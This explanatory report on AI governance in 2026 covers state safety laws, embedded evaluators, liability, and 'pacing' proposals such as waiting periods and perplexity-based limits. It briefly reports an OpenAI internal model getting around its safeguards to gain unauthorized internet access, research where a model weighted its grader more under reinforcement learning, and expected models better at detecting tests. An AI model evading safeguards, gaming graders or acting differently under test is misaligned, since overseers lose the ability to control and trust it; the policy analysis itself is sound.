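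These laws have nevertheless made companies explain their practices. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to show how its practices match the Californian and European requirements. Once a company has written down what it will do, employees, journalists and prosecutors can compare that with what it does. Employees and journalists could also check a voluntary promise, but no prosecutor would enforce it.

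The American laws may not last. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) cites a December 2025 order against an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime resulting from varying State laws", which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal those laws alone, and the administration has also asked Congress to override them. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists that plan, which would create no new regulator, as a proposal that Congress had not enacted by July. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, American frontier companies would face mostly voluntary safety rules at home, and the strictest binding rules would come from the European Union.

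### Evaluators inside the company

Most of these rules depend on what a company knows about its models and is willing to disclose. Even an honest company may not know enough. Anthropic, for example, did not discover its January break-in until August.

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor with ongoing access to an AI company, much like an employee's. An ordinary auditor reads a report that the company has prepared, or visits briefly, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI. An embedded evaluator could follow a model from early training, talk to the engineers and notice when a worrying result is left out of the final report. Such evaluators have begun work at Anthropic.

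Even with access, an evaluator who read only the company's internal reports would also have missed the January break-in. Finding it would have required searching the raw records of tests that nobody considered suspicious, which takes a lot of time and probably the help of an AI that might itself be unreliable.

What evaluators can do with their findings also matters. If the company can end their access, they may hesitate to embarrass it, and if they need its permission to publish, the public may see only favorable findings. Bank regulators solved a similar problem by placing their own examiners inside the largest banks. The banks can't dismiss these examiners, and the regulators can order changes. AI evaluators who answered to a government could have the same protection, but they would still need a standard to enforce, and the American laws don't provide one.

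So rules of this kind can catch a company that hides a known danger, skips a promised test or ignores its own staff. They are much less likely to catch a danger the company has sincerely misjudged. Even a correct warning doesn't stop anything unless someone with the authority to act on it is willing to delay a product.

### Making companies pay

Liability can fill some of these gaps because it doesn't depend on a regulator's list of dangers. A company that has to pay for any harm its models do has a reason to look for risks nobody else has thought of. In the United States, victims would usually have to prove that the company was careless, and its own published framework could help them show what care it had promised. In the European Union, new product liability rules will cover software from 9 December 2026, so people harmed by a defective AI product won't need to prove carelessness. Those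 rules would not have helped Hugging Face, though, because only individuals can claim compensation under them.

Liability works worst for the largest disasters, since a company can't pay more than it is worth, and nobody could sue if everyone died. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $100 billion. OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in September. For a company worth that much, the expected loss would be at most $14 billion. Its owners would have no financial reason to spend $50 billion on preventing the disaster, even though that would spare society $100 billion in expected harm.

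The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay extra for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. If 100 such accidents happened for every $10 trillion disaster, a company would owe an extra $86 billion for each one, to cover the $8.6 trillion it couldn't pay after the disaster. Courts would find that hard to impose, because the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm. An accident that did $100 million of damage would normally support less than $1 billion. A court would also have to estimate how close the accident had come to being a catastrophe, and even experts disagreed about that after the Hugging Face attack.

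## Is slowing AI down a workable course between racing and stopping?

Pacing would let companies keep improving their models, but no faster than people can learn to secure, test and control them. It is stricter than safety rules, audits and lawsuits, which leave a company free to build stronger models as fast as it can, and less strict than a pause or a ban, which would stop development. Supporters of pacing worry above all about recursive self-improvement.

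By the end of November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both proposed some form of pacing, and both companies had put off training some of their models.

### An option to buy time

The idea gained its name from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that employees of the leading AI companies published in July. It said that the world "may need the option to buy time", and that no company or country had the tools to do so. Its one request was that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It did not call for an immediate slowdown, and Fortune (2026) described these as tools for slowing down if that ever became necessary.

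The statement specified no speed, date or condition, which helps explain why the 1,171 signatories listed on its page include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. Some signatories wanted to go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity had to coordinate to slow the race if it was to survive. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

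Schulman also valued the statement because it let everyone see that others thought coordination might be necessary. That matters if the race is a stag hunt, in which each side will hold back only if it expects the others to. But signing a statement takes little effort, so it is much weaker evidence that a company will hold back than a delay that loses it money.

Sam Altman made a similar point that month, telling a podcast after the attack on Hugging Face that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to protect itself, according to Axios.

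### Amodei's three steps and five principles

In September Amodei turned the idea into a plan with three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that outsiders can check whether it is keeping its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
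3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) repeated the distinction more sharply in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

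Pacing and pausing are harder to separate than this suggests. A rule that forbids a company to train its next model until its safeguards are good enough is a pause until they are. Rivals could cheat on an international agreement to slow down as well as on one to pause, and both would need much the same inspections. Amodei's objection is stronger against stopping for a fixed or indefinite period than against stopping in general.

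His second essay proposed five principles, summarized by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, for a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

- Risk assessment: companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Testing and auditing: the government or licensed outsiders test the models and can block both their release and further training.
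- Embedded evaluators: companies have to admit them.
- A speed limit on self-improvement: a company has to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Pacing the frontier: companies may not train or deploy models beyond set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

This is much stricter than the laws of California and New York, which mostly require companies to publish and follow their own plans. It is a proposal from a company head, and Congress would have to pass it. Amodei wants it to let states set stricter rules, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they obey it.

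### What a waiting period would do

Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the difference to the pressure on laboratories to keep up in the race.

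A simple example shows how much the number matters. Suppose the next model takes 100 days of research at the present pace, and a new model would make that research s times as fast. During a wait of w days, the company carries on at the old pace. The next model then takes

w + (100 − w)/s

days in all.

| Waiting period | New model doubles the speed of research | New model makes research ten times as fast |
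|---|---|---|
| None | 50 days | 10 days |
| 14 days | 57 days | 23 days |
| 60 days | 80 days | 64 days |
| 90 days | 95 days | 91 days |

When research speeds up only modestly, a 14-day wait adds only a week. The wait has more effect when research speeds up sharply, which is the situation Amodei wants to prevent. But if every model needs the help of the one before it, a 14-day wait still allows up to 26 generations a year. A 60-day wait allows up to six, and a 90-day wait up to four. Four generations a year could still be very fast, though evaluators would have about three months with each model instead of two weeks.

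In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) did a similar calculation in anger. If humanity is six AI generations away from losing control, he wrote, six waits of 14 days gain it only 84 days. Even that assumes no progress during the waits, and if research went on at half speed, the gain would be 42 days.

The rule also needs definitions that a company can't easily get around. A developer could make several small improvements, each too minor to start the clock, or use a half-trained version of the model before the clock starts. It could also exploit the permission to do safety work, because some safety research makes models more capable, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. A regulator who saw only the dates couldn't tell what the model was being used for, but an evaluator inside the company could.

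### OpenAI's yardstick

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, a few hours after Amodei published his position. Altman and Brockman call it imperative to continue building smarter AI, but argue for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Downes (2026), writing under the same title, quotes their two principles, which are that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. Downes considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

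That is harsh but understandable, since a limit that keeps changing may never stop anyone. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an earlier essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the proposal more concrete. It proposes that companies measure progress by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. The essay came out while the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a report on AI speeding up AI research were alarming many people in the industry, according to *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026).

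A language model reads text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, the model's *loss* is the average of −ln p over the whole text. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI tests its models on private computer code that it keeps out of their training. The figures, most of them from The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), look like this when converted:

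| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What happened or may happen there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.90 | 2.5 | 40% | GPT-4o and o1 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Models began to solve open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities |

Pachocki doesn't know what those capabilities will be. He also expects models in that range to be harder to monitor and better at detecting tests. He therefore wants companies to agree on a first limit that they won't cross until they reach a concrete monitoring milestone, such as a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning.

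A limit on compute weakens every year as algorithms improve, but a limit on perplexity applies no matter how little compute a developer needs to reach it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Tenobrus of METR making this point and considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. Developers can also watch perplexity fall during training and stop at the limit, instead of discovering a dangerous ability afterwards.

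But the companies' scores aren't comparable. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models have the same total loss on a passage but one splits it into 30% more tokens, that model's loss per token is 23% lower. Each company also tests on its own code. An outside evaluator could solve both problems by scoring every model on the same secret text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

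Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised a more serious objection on 4 December. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The whole difference arose after pretraining, from methods such as reinforcement learning. Kaplan warned that if companies limited only pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning instead, and that this "may be a more dangerous path". Apollo and OpenAI's research on reward-seeking lends that fear some support, since their model gave more weight to its grader as reinforcement learning went on. Pachocki did propose combining perplexity with other measurements, which any workable limit would need to do.

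### What to measure, and who decides

AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* offers the American government four other ways to set a pace, and suggests starting with the simplest and working towards ones that are better but harder to carry out. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. To enforce it, the government could require companies to devote their computers to *inference* (running finished models) for outside customers. Companies would keep earning money and people would keep using AI models, but there would be no spare computers to train better ones.

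That option is plainly a pause, so even people who favour pacing may want to be able to pause. It would also leave few computers for safety experiments unless the rule exempted those experiments.

Alternatively, a government could set a minimum share of compute for safety work. Even if a 30% minimum cut the compute a company used for everything else by about a quarter, fivefold yearly growth in its total compute would make up the loss in about ten weeks. A fixed share would therefore support much more safety research but do little to slow progress.

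A *safety case* is a written argument, with evidence, that a particular model is safe enough for a particular use. If developers had to convince a regulator with one before continuing, the pace of development would depend on how well they understood their models. This comes closest to the basic idea of pacing, but it also relies most on the regulator's judgement, since a lenient regulator would slow nobody down and a strict one might never approve anything.

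| Way to set the pace | What someone has to measure | Likely judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause, with computers reserved for customers | How much compute serves outside users | Government | Stops safety experiments too, unless it exempts them |
| Minimum share for safety | How much compute goes to safety work | Government or embedded evaluators | Companies can relabel ordinary research |
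| Safety case | Whether an argument for safety holds up | Regulator or licensed assessor | Nobody yet knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe |
| Waiting period | How long a company has waited, and which research uses the model | Government agency | Small or half-finished improvements may escape it |
| Limit on capability | Perplexity and other test scores | The companies together, in OpenAI's version | Progress can move to whatever the tests miss |

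Who judges a model may matter more than which measure they use. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for stopping when a model fails a test of dangerous capabilities, set out four arrangements. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree with one another to pause. They could hire a single auditor and all pause if any of their models failed. Or the law could require them to run the tests and pause if they found a dangerous capability.

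OpenAI's two essays name no outside verifier or government overseer, according to The Rupture Brief, while Kaplan's reply calls for evaluators inside the laboratories. If companies both set and measure a limit, they can rewrite it when they reach it, a weakness that Anthropic's and OpenAI's own frameworks have already shown. The companies also have to agree among themselves. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had taken employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it was to reach agreement.

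### Too weak, too convenient or unnecessary

People who want a stop see pacing as a way to continue something reckless. Häggström compares the industry to a car travelling at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he took Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h, but after reading about the 14-day wait he raised his estimate to 85 km/h. He is among those who want companies to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander argued against that course in November, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin then defended it.

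Amodei proposes what he calls a race to the top. When Anthropic adopts a good practice, recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic because of it, and those companies become interested in the practice too. He thinks this works best if Anthropic leads, though he admits that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is drawing others into two races, one to superintelligence and one to a safety standard he considers "woefully inadequate". But he strongly agrees with Amodei that a federal law should be a minimum and that liability should remain.

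On 18 November, the day before Anthropic went public, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety criticized the company for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported. Senator Sanders's bill would go far beyond slowing AI down, by banning superintelligence and punishing those who build it.

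These critics are right that 14 days is very little if the danger is as near as Amodei says. Their argument is weaker against his proposed law, which would let evaluators block training altogether.

Karpf objects to the messenger, whose company was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares. He also insists that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on 30 November on the news of its delay, which gives Karpf's suspicion some support. One morning's trading proves little about motives, but it suggests that investors won't necessarily punish a company for slowing down a little. That weakens the claim by some executives that the market leaves them no choice.

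Other opponents think pacing is unnecessary or harmful. According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Musk's companies backed Amodei's September plan within hours, but Jensen Huang dissented and Washington then called it a hoax. Trump's adviser David Sacks also criticized it. The opponents' best argument is that stronger models help defenders too. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and its models found many of them. Slower progress would delay better tools of that kind. But Anthropic found those problems with models it already had, while it was postponing the next one.

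Polls have mostly found that Americans favor caution. In a Gallup survey published in September 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. In a Future of Life Institute poll the following month, 64% wanted superhuman AI never to be built, or to be built only once developers had proved it safe and controllable. Both polls predate the break-ins of 2026, and the institute was campaigning for a prohibition at the time. Neither included a question about what people would give up for a slower pace, such as growth in their pensions. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, expected politics to move toward caution too, because the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and calls for new restrictions were growing.

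### Would it be legal to slow down together?

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit production, and an agreement to delay better models closely resembles that. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) warned that companies might avoid even beneficial cooperation for fear of investigation.

The fear of legal action soon proved reasonable. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

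Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose their own way to structure safety talks. Companies could use an exemption to shut out smaller competitors or hold back products that would lower prices. Guidance from regulators would be less drastic. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could say that they will judge good-faith safety research under the *rule of reason*, which means that a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of treating it as illegal whatever its purpose. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts it had asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

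Shared safety tests would probably be fairly easy to defend under that rule. A joint pause would be harder to defend because its whole purpose is to delay products. Lawfare calls it the most acute form of the problem, and quotes one market-leading company as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others at the frontier verifiably did the same. Such an offer may be worth little if accepting it could expose both companies to legal action.

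Antitrust law is a weak argument that restraint is futile, though, because Congress can change it. A law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 days would need no agreement among them. Companies can also slow down separately, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. Antitrust law does make it difficult for rivals to agree to slow down without government involvement.

### A hotline and a quarrel with China

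There has been little progress toward an agreement with China either. During a state visit in September 2026, the White House announced an incident-reporting hotline with China and encouraged further cooperation. Amodei applauded this in a footnote to his November essay.

A hotline could help in an emergency. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into Chinese systems, the American government could explain that nobody had ordered the attack, and the two countries could shut it down together. But a hotline doesn't limit anyone's research or show either government what the other is building. It is closest to the direct link for written messages that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which was meant to reduce the risk of accidental war but left both sides free to build more missiles.

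The reaction from China was to call pacing a "Cold War tactic". The charge is partly true of Amodei's plan, which combines coordination with strict controls on chip exports. He has written that pacing could give American companies time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". A Chinese official could reasonably read this as an invitation to stay behind. The controls do help with pacing, since American companies can slow down for longer without losing their lead if their rivals are further behind. Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. But the same controls that make it safer for the United States to slow down alone may also make China less willing to join in.

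### Did anything slow down?

Both leading companies delayed some of their work in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. It said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

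Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better ways of detecting misuse. Constantin (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that this delayed some launches. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to safety and security, and more than 100 others were following. These moves may slow the company more than the pause does.

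Model releases had not visibly slowed by early December. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei's second essay, and it set a record on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it about a week later. But a slowdown would show up late in releases, because companies begin work on models long before releasing them. If Anthropic's next model starts training six weeks late, customers will not notice until 2027.

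Other signs pointed towards faster progress. The day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement. Anthropic had said a few weeks earlier that it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. If AI doubles the speed of a company's research, the company makes up a six-week delay within six weeks.

In the autumn of 2026, two fierce competitors each accepted a delay without a treaty, a law or an antitrust waiver. That doesn't fit the strongest version of the futility argument, that no company can slow down while its rivals carry on. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But neither company gave up its position among the leaders, and both chose how long to wait. Anthropic describes its measures as experiments, and it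 will decide for itself in January whether it has made enough progress to start training.
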